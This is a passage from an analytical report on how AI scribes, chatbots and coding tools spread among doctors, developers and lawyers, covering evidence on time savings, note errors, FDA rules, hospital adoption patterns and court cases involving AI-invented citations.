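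Doctors in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, so their reports of feeling better may partly reflect the pleasure of getting one. This is a greater concern for *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which had no comparison group. In that study, the share of participants with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent within 30 days.

Rotenstein and colleagues had a much larger sample but did not assign scribes at random. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, or 10 percent less, and saw about one extra patient every two weeks. The time they spent on records outside working hours did not change significantly. Clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time,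 but heavy use may not have been the cause, since people who find a tool useful also use it more.

By comparison, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that a programme of human scribes at two academic emergency departments cut documentation time by 36 percent. Emergency work differs from clinic work, but the gap suggests that AI scribes still leave doctors a lot of documentation to do.

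*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that pooled studies of AI scribes, found low-certainty evidence that they save time. The average estimate was a saving, but the plausible range ran from a large saving to a moderate loss.

Doctors report more relief from AI scribes than the minutes saved would explain. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-centre study, thinks the time saved is unlikely to account for all of the fall in burnout seen in earlier studies. Part of the relief may come from being able to pay more attention to patients. Dutch cardiologists who tried a scribe wrote in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that eye contact and listening improved at once because the keyboard was no longer in the way.

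### Errors in the notes

The cardiologists also give examples of their scribe's errors. It transcribed *pantoprazole*, a stomach drug, as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and turned the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. A doctor will spot either at a glance. In a worse error, the scribe added "Advice: continue chemotherapy" to the draft for a patient who had mentioned having cancer. A cardiologist should not be giving that advice, but it reads like something a doctor would write.

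Omissions are probably harder to catch than nonsense, because nothing in the note points to a symptom that the AI scribe left out. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and checked 356 of them for omissions, wrong inclusions, invented content and bias. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

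The researchers also had the vendor's figures for how much of each draft the doctors changed. Such figures come free with the software, but they are hard to interpret because a doctor who changes nothing may have received a perfect draft or may not have read it.

Consultant360's summary of the Wisconsin trial reports that the notes did not lose accuracy or quality, which is reassuring for that one product and setting. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) found errors that they thought needed evaluating to limit the risk to patients.

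### Why scribes spread so fast

Doctors are adopting AI quickly because they are burned out and "hungry for solutions", according to Margaret Lozovatsky, a senior AMA official quoted in *Doctors often hesitate on tech changes. Why AI is different* (Henry, 2025). The pulse oximeter also relieved a worry its users already had. Unlike the electronic record, an AI scribe mostly helps the person who has to write the note.

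Employers had the same motive. In the survey by Poon and colleagues, 72 percent of health systems ranked reducing the burden on staff among their top two goals for AI, and few ranked profit margins that high. The extra patients that scribe users saw at the five academic centres brought in only $167 a month per clinician.

AI scribes are also easy to try. A doctor can use one for an afternoon and drop it, whereas a hospital had to buy a CT scanner to find out whether it wanted one. Scribes need little new equipment, and by June 2025 the marketplace of Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic records, listed 12 scribes. They depend on electronic records already being in place, so HITECH's subsidies for those records indirectly helped scribes too.

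Hospitals can't have bought AI scribes mainly because of evidence that they save time, since much of the buying came before that evidence. In mid-2025, DAX was one of the three most common scribes in hospitals that used Epic's records. Months later, Lukac and colleagues published a trial in which it saved no significant time.

### What the FDA regulates

Most of these tools have reached doctors without FDA review. A 2016 law excludes several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including administrative support, electronic patient records and some decision support (Faruq and Deoras, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). A scribe that only drafts a note fits most naturally under records or administration, but the FDA has not said so explicitly. The agency's latest guidance does not address the wider range of documentation tools, according to the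 law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026).

The rules are more detailed for software that helps a doctor decide on a diagnosis or treatment. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, sets out four conditions for staying outside regulation:

- The software does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
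- It works from ordinary medical information about the patient or from published medical knowledge.
- It supports or recommends, and leaves the judgement to a health professional.
- It lets that professional check the basis of each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

In the 2022 version, the FDA also expected software to offer more than one option. It now says it does not intend to enforce its requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Cooley called this a significant departure in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

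One of the FDA's examples helps explain why text tools have had an easier path than image tools. The FDA does not enforce its device rules on software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a report summary with a specific diagnosis, for the radiologist to review. If the same software analyses the image itself, it remains a regulated device. The FDA may also choose not to enforce the rules on software that predicts a patient's general risk of a heart attack, but not on software that predicts one in the next 24 hours, because a hurried doctor has less time to question the prediction.

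Cooley points out that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. Medicine has better evidence, including the experiments in which mammogram readers missed more of the cancers that CAD had left unmarked. The fourth condition has a weakness that seems to me more serious than the thin citation, because it covers whether a doctor could check the recommendation but not whether doctors do.

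 The condition is about design, and a reference that nobody opens satisfies it.

General chatbots are outside the FDA's authority, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. It reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI, the kind that writes text. A lawyer told the publication that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

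In August the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper proposes no change in policy. By early November hundreds of comments had arrived, and the FDA still had to develop its policy, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

In the AMA's 2026 survey, 88 percent of doctors said it was important that a trusted body validate an AI tool's safety and efficacy. Most of them were already using AI, and the FDA had not reviewed the tools they used most.

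### Use without the employer's approval

A doctor with a phone can ask a chatbot about a patient without going through the hospital's purchasing department. The AMA found that 77 percent of doctors used AI outside work at least once a week, and 35 percent used it daily, so most already know how to use it.

Neither the AMA nor Poon and colleagues measured unapproved use. The AMA asked doctors which uses they had taken up, but not who had supplied the tool. Poon and colleagues asked health systems about their own projects, and did not report on looking up research, which became doctors' most common use of AI.

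In 2024, 12 percent of doctors surveyed by the AMA said they used AI to summarise patients' charts. In another survey that autumn, only 3 of 42 health systems had even limited use of AI chart summaries in their clinics, and none had deployed them fully. Some of the doctors using AI summaries may have been in pilots or worked for other kinds of employer, but others had probably found a tool themselves.

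In 2026, 71 percent of doctors were somewhat or very concerned about patients' privacy when using AI tools that their institution had not provided, compared with 42 percent for tools it had. If a hospital doesn't know its doctors are using a chatbot, it can't check what patient information they enter or how good the answers are.

### Who is behind

*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), by researchers at Emory University, is the best test of whether large hospitals lead again, as they did with CT. It uses Epic's records to identify which hospitals had an AI scribe in June 2025. Of the 2,784 American hospitals that used Epic, 62.6 percent had one. The table compares the Epic hospitals with community hospitals in 1980, using shares calculated from the published figures.

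| Beds | With a CT scanner, May 1980 | Epic hospitals with a scribe, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 or more | about 78% | about 73% |
| Under 400 | about 11% | about 61% |

The gradient remains but is much flatter. A CT scanner needed about 25 patients a week to break even, while a hospital can buy AI scribes for any number of doctors.

This method understates the gap, however. The researchers counted a hospital as an adopter if its health system had a scribe or was installing one, so a small rural hospital in a large system counts even if none of its doctors has used the scribe. The data also leave out hospitals without Epic, which make up more than half of the total. If none of those hospitals had a scribe, the national share would be 27 percent.

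Adoption varied more by hospital ownership than by size. After statistical adjustment, it was 70 percent in non-profit hospitals, 45 percent in government hospitals and 29 percent in for-profit ones. For-profit hospitals had also been slower to adopt electronic records. Hospitals outside metropolitan areas trailed metropolitan ones by about 10 percentage points, and hospitals with the weakest finances trailed stronger ones by about the same amount. Teaching hospitals were not ahead of non-teaching hospitals.

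Small practices may lag less in using AI overall than in using AI scribes. Lozovatsky said that the AMA's 2024 survey found no "huge difference" between private practices and large health systems, which surprised her. That survey counted any use of AI, and a chatbot costs a doctor working alone no more than it costs one at a hospital.

Scribes suit some clinical work better than others. At the five academic centres, primary care physicians were among those who saved the most time. The Dutch cardiologists found that their scribe suited routine follow-up visits, where the vocabulary is predictable. Anesthesiologists and pathologists have few conversations for a scribe to write up. Nurses have many, but in late 2024 only one of the health systems that Poon and colleagues surveyed had deployed an ambient tool for nurses, and only in limited areas, although the same managers were buying scribes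 for doctors.

Strict data rules could also slow the spread of scribes, because the software records a private conversation and often sends it to another company's computers. European law gives health data special protection, but the Dutch cardiologists still used a scribe inside their electronic record, and England has introduced one across a region's primary and hospital care. These examples don't show how many other places the rules held back.

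## AI among lawyers and software developers

Doctors have adopted AI mainly for reading and writing, which also take up most of a lawyer's or software developer's day. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, researchers judged both professions highly exposed to AI. Developers have since handed much of their writing to AI, and those at one leading company have handed over nearly all of it. Lawyers have been more cautious, although some have filed court documents citing cases that an AI invented.

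### Possible use and observed use

In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Labor market impacts of AI*. The paper compares what language models could do in an occupation with what people already do with Claude. Its estimate of what models could do comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated the tasks that make up American occupations. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if it would also need software built around the model, and 0 otherwise.

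Anthropic calls its own measure "observed exposure". A task counts as covered if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. A covered task gets full weight when Claude does all of it and half weight when a person works through it with Claude. Anthropic then averages the tasks in an occupation, weighted by the time each one takes. For example, a clerk might spend 40 percent of the day on letters that Claude can write alone, 20 percent on research done with Claude's help, and 40 percent meeting clients. The clerk's observed exposure would be 40 + 10 + 0, or 50 percent.

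The table uses the figures that Yanatma (2026), in *How AI will reshape work*, took from the study.

| Occupation group | Possible | Observed | Observed as a share of possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 94.3% | 35.8% | 38% |
| Office and administrative | 90.0% | 34.3% | 38% |
| Business and finance | 94.3% | 28.4% | 30% |
| Sales | 62.0% | 26.9% | 43% |
| Legal | 89.0% | 20.4% | 23% |
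| Architecture and engineering | 84.8% | about 4% | 5% |

Anthropic's own text gives a slightly lower observed figure for computer work, 33 percent. That group includes many people who do not mainly write code, and the figure for computer programmers alone is 75 percent.

Law is almost as exposed as software in principle, and far more than healthcare, where the possible share is 59.9 percent. But people use Claude for a much smaller part of what it could do in law. Anthropic suggests that use generally lags because of the models' limitations, legal constraints, the need for special software, and the time people need to check the output. Its example is authorising drug refills, which Eloundou and colleagues rated as a task that a language model could speed up by itself, but which Anthropic has not seen Claude doing.

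A task counts toward observed exposure once AI use for it passes a threshold, so the 20.4 percent figure for law is not the share of lawyers who use AI or the share of legal work that AI does. Anthropic sorts requests by task and cannot be sure of the user's job. A shopkeeper who asks Claude to check a lease adds to the legal figure, while a lawyer who uses another company's research tool may not affect it. Claude is especially popular for coding, so the data probably exaggerate the gap between software and law.

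*Working with AI*, an independent study by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), partly answers that objection. They sorted 200,000 American conversations from 2024 with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot by the kind of work involved, then scored each occupation by how often, how successfully and how broadly the chatbot helped with its activities. Computer, sales and office jobs again scored near the top, although Copilot is a general chatbot and not a tool known for coding. Across occupations, the scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Microsoft also sells AI, but its study drew on different users and a different method.

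The medical histories suggest that the possible share should not be used by default as the ceiling K of a diffusion curve. A CT scanner could have worked in any hospital with 80 beds, but hardly any hospitals of that size bought one. Legal use, at 20.4 percent, would still be in its early stages if the ceiling were the possible share of 89 percent, but about halfway to a ceiling of 40 percent. The possible share also rests on what models could do in early 2023, so it may now be too low for some tasks.

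Exposure doesn't forecast job losses either. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) matched the Copilot scores to American employment data and found that high-scoring occupations gained jobs and pay overall between 2019 and 2024. The data end before AI wrote most of the code at any leading lab. Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but some evidence that employers had slowed hiring of workers aged 22 to 25.

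### How much code AI writes

The companies that build AI report the highest shares of AI-written code, though they do not all count the same thing.

| Who | Period | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Code contributions that Claude wrote | over 90% |
| Google | April 2026 | New code that AI generated | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Code changes that a human steered or contributed to | about 88% |
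| Respondents to a survey by Sonar | 2025 | Their own code that AI wrote or significantly helped with | 42% |

*Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports from an amended filing for Anthropic's planned share sale that each of the company's engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That doesn't mean each engineer got 45 times as much done, because a model can write a long program as easily as a short one, and someone has to maintain the code afterwards.

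The AI-generated share of Google's new code rose to 75 percent from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), though engineers still have to approve the code. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, that rise over about half a year implies a growth rate of roughly 2.2 a year, compared with about 0.9 for the pulse oximeter. The comparison is loose, because the oximeter figure tracks adoption across many hospitals and Google's tracks depth of use inside one company, but it shows how fast use can grow in a profession once everyone has the tool.

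The figure for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, comes from Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It does not contradict the others, because AI can write all the code in a change that a human still steers. For example, a developer can describe the change, let AI write every line, and then correct the result twice. DeepMind's measure is more useful for forecasting human review, since it shows that about 12 percent of changes went through without a human steering or contributing.

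By DeepMind's account, having AI write more code did not quickly speed up its research. In October, the lab reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. By late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new AI a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

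Ordinary firms are further behind, though it is hard to say how far. Sonar, which sells software for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. They estimated from memory that AI wrote or helped write 42 percent of their code. According to EconoTimes, no one has measured the share across the whole industry. Some firms outside the AI business have gone much further than Sonar's average. According to Broady and colleagues, the music service Spotify announced that most of its developers now review AI-written code and no longer need to write their own.

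AI use seems shallow outside software departments. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business users of Claude who do not code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. Spending is a rough guide to depth of use, because prices differ and the cost of a given task has been falling. *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace* (Rinehart, 2026), an opinion article, draws on business surveys to argue that most firms use AI somewhere but have not moved beyond pilot projects. Managers blamed poor data, computer systems that do not connect, and the difficulty of measuring any gain. New technologies, not only AI, often stall because firms must reorganise before they benefit.

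### Why developers moved so fast

A developer usually finds out within minutes whether a piece of code works. Most serious projects have automated tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. An AI coding tool can run these tests itself, read the error messages and try again before any person looks at the result. Tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for, so code with a security hole can pass all of them. Even so, developers usually get feedback much sooner than radiologists, who may wait two years to learn that a mark they dismissed on a mammogram was cancer.

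Developers can also undo most mistakes. They keep every earlier version of a program, so they can go back to one if a change breaks something. This makes it less risky to try a tool that is often wrong. Going back does not help when the faulty code has already leaked customers' data, and firms that write software for aircraft or pacemakers cannot be as tolerant of errors.

Nobody needs a licence to write software, so a developer can accept AI's code without breaking a professional rule, and a person with no training can have AI build a working app. In law and medicine, one named licence holder is answerable for the result and so has a reason to adopt AI more slowly.

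The people who build AI models are software developers. When the tool gets something wrong at Anthropic or Google, the person who notices may work near the person who can fix it. The engineers who built computer-aided detection (CAD), by contrast, did not read mammograms for a living. AI companies that build tools for their own developers can also sell them more easily, because other developers want much the same thing.

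Two professions are too few to show how much each of these causes contributed, but some evidence suggests that the design of the tool matters as well as the kind of work. Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code, which is used mostly by developers and can act on files directly, with its chat product and Cowork, an office assistant. It rated how much Claude decided by itself on a scale of 1 to 5. The rating was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and about two-thirds of the overall difference came from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks. The typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but one instruction in Claude Code.

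People who choose Claude Code may already be more willing to delegate, so the tool's design may not be the only reason they delegate more. If the design does matter, lawyers may delegate more once they have tools that act on a whole case file instead of answering one question at a time.

### Large firms and lawyers who work alone

The American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey found that AI use was most common in the largest law firms and least common among lawyers who work alone. Large hospitals likewise adopted CT scanners before small ones, but the cause must be different, since a scanner needed 25 patients to pay for it and a lawyer can subscribe to a chatbot for a few dollars a week.

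A large firm can afford research software built for lawyers, staff to test it, and a committee to negotiate how the supplier handles clients' confidential information. A lawyer working alone has to do the testing and negotiating between clients, but needs nobody's permission to use AI. A survey of the products firms have bought will miss solo lawyers who type questions into ChatGPT, just as surveys of hospital managers probably missed many doctors who used AI on their own.

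Lawyers at small and big firms may use different tools for the same task. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known American case of invented citations, the lawyers said they used ChatGPT partly because their firm's limited research subscription made it hard to find federal cases. Lawyers at a big firm would have had the full subscription.

### Court rules and hourly bills

American courts and bar associations mostly allow lawyers to use AI and hold them responsible for the result. Under the federal courts' Rule 11, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, tells law firm managers to set clear policies on generative AI. It says that how much lawyers should check the AI's output depends on the tool and the task, but it sets no numerical standard.

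According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers certify how they had used AI but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit imposed a certification requirement for two years, but only on one firm it had punished. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

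These rules in effect require human review, which uses up part of the time that AI saves. Even specialist products need this review. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading legal research tools gave invented or false information 17 to 33 percent of the time. Those tools look up real documents before answering, which reduces inventions but does not eliminate them. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer who must still check every citation saves less time than the speed of the draft suggests.

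Hourly billing weakens the incentive further. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour for a brief that takes ten hours, and AI cuts the work to four hours, including checking. The bill falls from $3,000 to $1,200, and the lawyer loses $1,800 unless work for another client fills the six free hours. Opinion 512 also says that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend, so the lawyer cannot keep the saving by billing for all ten hours.

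Other lawyers benefit when AI saves them time. A lawyer who takes a share of the settlement in an injury case earns the same for four hours' work as for ten. So does one who charges a fixed fee, at least until clients ask for a lower one, and Opinion 512 warns that a fixed fee may become unreasonable if AI makes the work much quicker. A company's own lawyers are salaried and usually welcome the extra time. These groups belong in separate niches, because the same tool raises the hourly earnings of some lawyers and cuts the income of others. Similarly, hospitals paid for electronic records while insurers kept much of the savings.

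Clients may change this. A company that pays by the hour can see what AI does in its own legal department and refuse to pay an outside firm for hours that AI would have saved. Large corporate clients are better placed to refuse than someone who hires a lawyer once in a lifetime.

### Invented citations

Language models sometimes invent court decisions with plausible names, dates and quotations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, the lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000.

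The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin lists court decisions of this kind from around the world in *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes cases in which the court found or implied that someone relied on material that AI made up, plus a few in which this was only alleged. The list had 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025), 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October 2026. It grew by about four cases a day until May 2026 and about five a day after that.

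Vaquill downloaded the list in October 2026 and counted 1,492 American cases. People without a lawyer were responsible for 885 of them, or 59 percent, and lawyers for 587, or 39 percent. The rest involved others, such as expert witnesses and judges. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there had already been 361 in 2026 by October. At that pace, the 2026 total would be somewhat more than twice the 2025 total, which was about fifteen times the 2024 total.

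The count depends on how many lawyers use AI, how often it invents something, how often anyone notices, and how many decisions reach Charlotin. Growth in any one of these could hide a fall in another, so it would be a mistake to read the trend in the count as the bend in an S-curve.

Charlotin's list does not record law firm size, so it cannot show how many of the lawyers worked alone. In 2025, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University looked up the lawyers in an earlier set of American cases and found that the great majority practised alone or in small firms. Many American lawyers in private practice do, so they would account for many of the cases even if all lawyers were equally careless. The result is still surprising given the ABA's finding that the largest firms use AI most.

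Courts name ChatGPT more often than any other tool, in about 57 of the 587 cases involving American lawyers. But in 466 cases the list gives the tool as implied or unidentified. In 30 to 40 cases the named tool is a product sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw's CoCounsel, so a firm that bans only ChatGPT has not solved the problem.

### What happens to the lawyers

Most of these lawyers receive only a warning or have to make a modest payment. Of the 587 American cases, 116 led to a professional sanction, and 158 list a sum of money. These sums, which include the other side's legal costs as well as fines, have a median of $3,000. The largest was $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the lawyers had deleted the invented decisions but kept the legal arguments that rested on them. The court called this a cover-up.

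Courts often punish lawyers more for how they respond to an error than for the error itself. A Colorado lawyer noticed his false citations before a hearing, said nothing, and then blamed an intern. His licence was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more open. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and made a similar remark.

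Lawyers who cite invented cases do not always lose. In one decision covered by AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course about AI, but still granted part of what he had asked for. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the inventions because they were right about the law. A median payment of $3,000 and a small chance of being caught may do little to deter a lawyer in a hurry. The damage to the lawyer's reputation is probably worse, especially now that anyone can search a public list of such cases.

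### Why caught cases may mislead

Readers could easily conclude from the list that AI errors in law come mainly from people without lawyers and from small firms. But an error reaches the list only after several things have happened, which a simple formula shows:

listed cases = filings made with AI × share with an invented citation × chance that a court notices and writes about it

Suppose small firms and large firms each file 10,000 documents written with AI, and 1 in 100 of each group's documents cites a case that does not exist. Each group has then filed 100 documents with errors. If courts write about 30 of the small firms' errors and 5 of the large firms', a list of those decisions will include six times as many from small firms, even though both groups made errors at the same rate.

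The last term could well differ in that way. A large firm that discovers a false citation after filing has the staff to correct it the same day, and the other side may agree to let the matter drop. Judges may look harder at a clumsy filing from someone without a lawyer. The bias could also run the other way. When two people without lawyers sue each other, neither may have the skill or time to look up the other's cases, so errors go unnoticed unless the judge checks.

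Small firms may also make more errors per filing. Their lawyers have fewer colleagues to read a draft and, like the lawyers in *Mata*, more limited research subscriptions. The list fits this explanation and unequal detection equally well.

Some of the errors AI introduces into lawyers' work rarely come to light. An invented case is easy to expose because a search finds nothing, but somebody has to read a real case to notice that the AI has misdescribed it. Courtrooms may be among the places where these errors are most likely to be found, because an opponent gains by finding them, but most legal work never goes before a judge. Nobody is paid to attack a letter of advice, and a mistake in a will may stay hidden until the client dies.

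Charlotin says his database does not cover all fake citations, and he told NPR he suspected there were "many, many, many more". Checking every citation in a random sample of filings would give an estimate of the true rate. If 1 filing in 100 contained a fake citation, a sample of about 1,500 would place the rate between roughly 0.5 and 1.5 percent. Separate samples for large firms, small firms and people without lawyers would show which group makes these errors most often. Charlotin has built a program that checks references automatically, and such software could do much of this work.

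## Which groups adopt first, and why uptake stalls

Developers at Anthropic handed nearly all of their coding to AI within four years of ChatGPT's release, but only about half of American radiologists used any AI six years after the FDA authorised the first deep-learning stroke alert. The older medical tools spread just as unevenly. The times in the table run from the year in the first column until about half of the fastest niche used the tool, and then until nearly all of it did.

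| Case and start | Half, then near-full use in the leading niche | First adopters | Last adopters | Who paid | Who decided | Evidence at the time | Cause of any stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scanners, 1973 | Large hospitals: about 4 years, then 7 | Large private hospitals | Small, veterans' and city hospitals | Insurers, later Medicare | Hospital managers | Accurate diagnosis, little on health | Too few patients, or no capital |
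| Pulse oximeters, 1983 | North American operating rooms: about 5 years, then 7 | North American anesthesiologists | Hospitals in poor countries | Hospitals | Hospitals, pressed by anesthesiologists | No large trial until 1993 | Price, and staff who leave the device unused |
| Electronic records, 2009 subsidy | Subsidised hospitals: about 4 years, then 9 | Large, urban and teaching hospitals | Unsubsidised hospitals and nursing homes | Hospitals, with federal money | Hospital managers | Modest benefits | Savings went to others; upkeep costs |
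| CAD, 1998 | American clinics: about 8 years, then 14 | American clinics | European programmes with two readers | Medicare and private insurers | Clinic owners | Laboratory tests | None while the fee lasted |
| AI image reading, 2018 | Radiologists using any AI: about 6 years, then not yet | Stroke teams | Readers of routine scans | Hospitals, mostly without a fee | Hospitals and screening programmes | Strong for breast screening, thin elsewhere | Narrow tools, time spent checking, no fee |
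| Scribes and chatbots, 2023 | Hospitals with Epic's records: about 2 years, then not yet | Non-profit health systems | For-profit and poorer hospitals | Employers, or doctors themselves | Employers and doctors | Small savings of time | Adopters use scribes in a minority of visits |
| AI in software and law, 2022 | Code at AI companies: about 3 years, then 4 | Developers at AI companies | Lawyers who work alone | Employers, or lawyers themselves | Developers, firms and lawyers | Quick tests in software, invented citations in law | In law, checking and hourly bills |

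The times are rough and hard to compare, because the software figures measure depth of use (the share of code that AI writes) while the others measure adoption. The scribe figure includes hospitals that were still installing the scribes. The start dates are also a matter of choice. Electronic records took half a century if we count from the 1960s, when American hospitals began to computerise their billing.

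In five of the seven cases, half of the leading niche had the tool within about five years. The slowest groups took much longer. For example, three decades after the pulse oximeter went on sale, tens of thousands of operating theatres in poor countries still had none.

### What the early adopters had in common

Uptake is usually fast when the person who decides on a tool also benefits from it. A doctor with a scribe spends less of the evening writing notes, and a developer sees within minutes whether the AI's code works. Few doctors pressed for electronic records, which meant more typing for them while much of the savings went to insurers. Computer-aided detection (CAD) fits this pattern only if "benefit" includes money. It did not help radiologists find more cancers, but clinics used it on most women's mammograms, and the clinic owners gained a fee.

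Payment clearly sped up the adoption of CAD and, by most estimates, electronic records. But oximeters and scribes spread without a separate fee, and England spent billions on electronic records that its hospitals mostly did not get. Money seems to matter most when a tool offers its users little benefit. Anesthesiologists wanted the oximeter, and scribes relieve doctors of a chore, so neither needed a subsidy.

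Tools that fit into existing work also tend to spread early. An oximeter clips to a finger, and a stroke alert only changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans. CT is an exception. It required a new machine and people to run it, but it spread quickly because it replaced painful and sometimes deadly tests and earned money. Electronic records changed almost every task on the ward, but nearly every hospital that the government paid to adopt them did so.

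Large hospitals often adopt first because they have more capital and IT staff. But many of the largest veterans' hospitals had no CT scanner in 1980, and English family doctors computerised before English hospitals did. Size also matters less when a tool is cheap, so large hospitals had a much smaller lead with AI scribes than with CT scanners.

Legal cover has been the weakest predictor of first use. Courts treated the oximeter as a basic standard by 1987, which pushed the last anesthesiologists to get one. But hardly anyone used CAD after the FDA approved it in 1998 until Medicare raised the fee, and doctors took up general chatbots that no regulator had reviewed. The law has more effect on how heavily a tool is used, because it can require a person to check every result.

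Proof that a tool improves health hardly predicts uptake. None of the four older tools had such proof when they spread. European breast screening is the exception, because the people who run national programmes wanted a large trial before they removed a human reader.

These conditions probably act together. For *Understanding AI adoption in healthcare organisations* (2026), Ali, Prikshat and colleagues interviewed 29 people responsible for health-care AI in several countries, who described unclear liability, payment, staff skills and data quality as linked. In their accounts, an accurate tool made a difference only where the organisation had the skills to run it and knew who would answer for its errors. The study covers prediction software, not generative AI, and relies on expert interviews rather than usage data. But HITECH fits the idea, because hospitals with managers, capital and IT staff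 responded to its payments far more than doctors in small offices did.

### Two tests on wider data

Anyone can find a pattern in seven cases, so the conditions need a test on data from elsewhere.

Novikov, Singer and Milstein (2024) compared medical specialties in *Innovation Diffusion Across 13 Specialties and Associated Clinician Characteristics*, using a survey of 654 clinicians in late 2020. The survey covered 62 new ways of delivering care that were meant to improve quality and reduce waste. Each clinician saw only those chosen for their own specialty, and said whether they had heard of each one and whether they knew of a nearby organisation that was using it or planning to.

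On average, obstetricians had heard of 73 percent of the innovations, oncologists 62 percent, primary care doctors 44 percent, neurologists 31 percent and emergency doctors 24 percent. Clinicians also scored higher on a combined scale from 0 to 3 if more of their income depended on their performance. Those with more than three-quarters of their income at stake averaged 1.61, and those with a quarter or less averaged 1.07. Supervisors of several units scored 1.27, and clinicians with no supervisory role 1.03.

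This is weak evidence that payment matters. The group with the most income at stake had only about 30 people. More importantly, the survey measured what clinicians knew, not whether they had adopted anything. The ranking of specialties may also reflect which innovations were on each specialty's list. For example, the emergency doctors' list included a scheme in which teams of nurses control patients' high blood pressure, which is not usually part of emergency care.

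The survey, run two years before ChatGPT, also asked clinicians how useful AI would be. Those who knew of more organisations using the innovations gave higher ratings to AI that helps with decisions. Clinicians rated AI that writes up visits highly regardless of how many such organisations they knew of. That fits the later spread of AI scribes well beyond the usual early adopters.

The other test, in Gan's *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), compares whole sectors of the economy. In an American government survey, the share of firms that reported using AI in 2017 ranged from 1.5 percent in agriculture to 7.1 percent in information, the sector that includes software and publishing. Across 19 sectors, the 2017 share had a correlation of 0.89 with the share of firms using AI in 2025 and 2026, so the sectors that led before generative AI existed mostly still led.

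The 2017 figures may predict later use so strongly mainly because they reflect how readily each sector adopts digital tools. They also had a correlation of 0.92 with firms' use of cloud computing and 0.90 with their use of specialised software, so a forecaster could have ranked the sectors almost as well by their general use of digital tools. The result depends on the measure too. When Gan counted the share of employees who worked at AI-using firms instead of the share of firms, the correlation with later use fell to 0.32, because a few large companies in retail, transport and manufacturing dominated the count.

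The prediction also weakens within a sector, where most niches lie. Gan measured how many AI specialists, such as statisticians and computer scientists, each industry employed in 2016. Among industries in the same sector, that number had a correlation of only 0.21 with later AI use. Published figures were missing or zero for 158 of 198 industries, so the true link could be stronger. For now, a forecaster can use a sector's past to predict that law firms will probably adopt AI before farms, but not which law firms will adopt it first.

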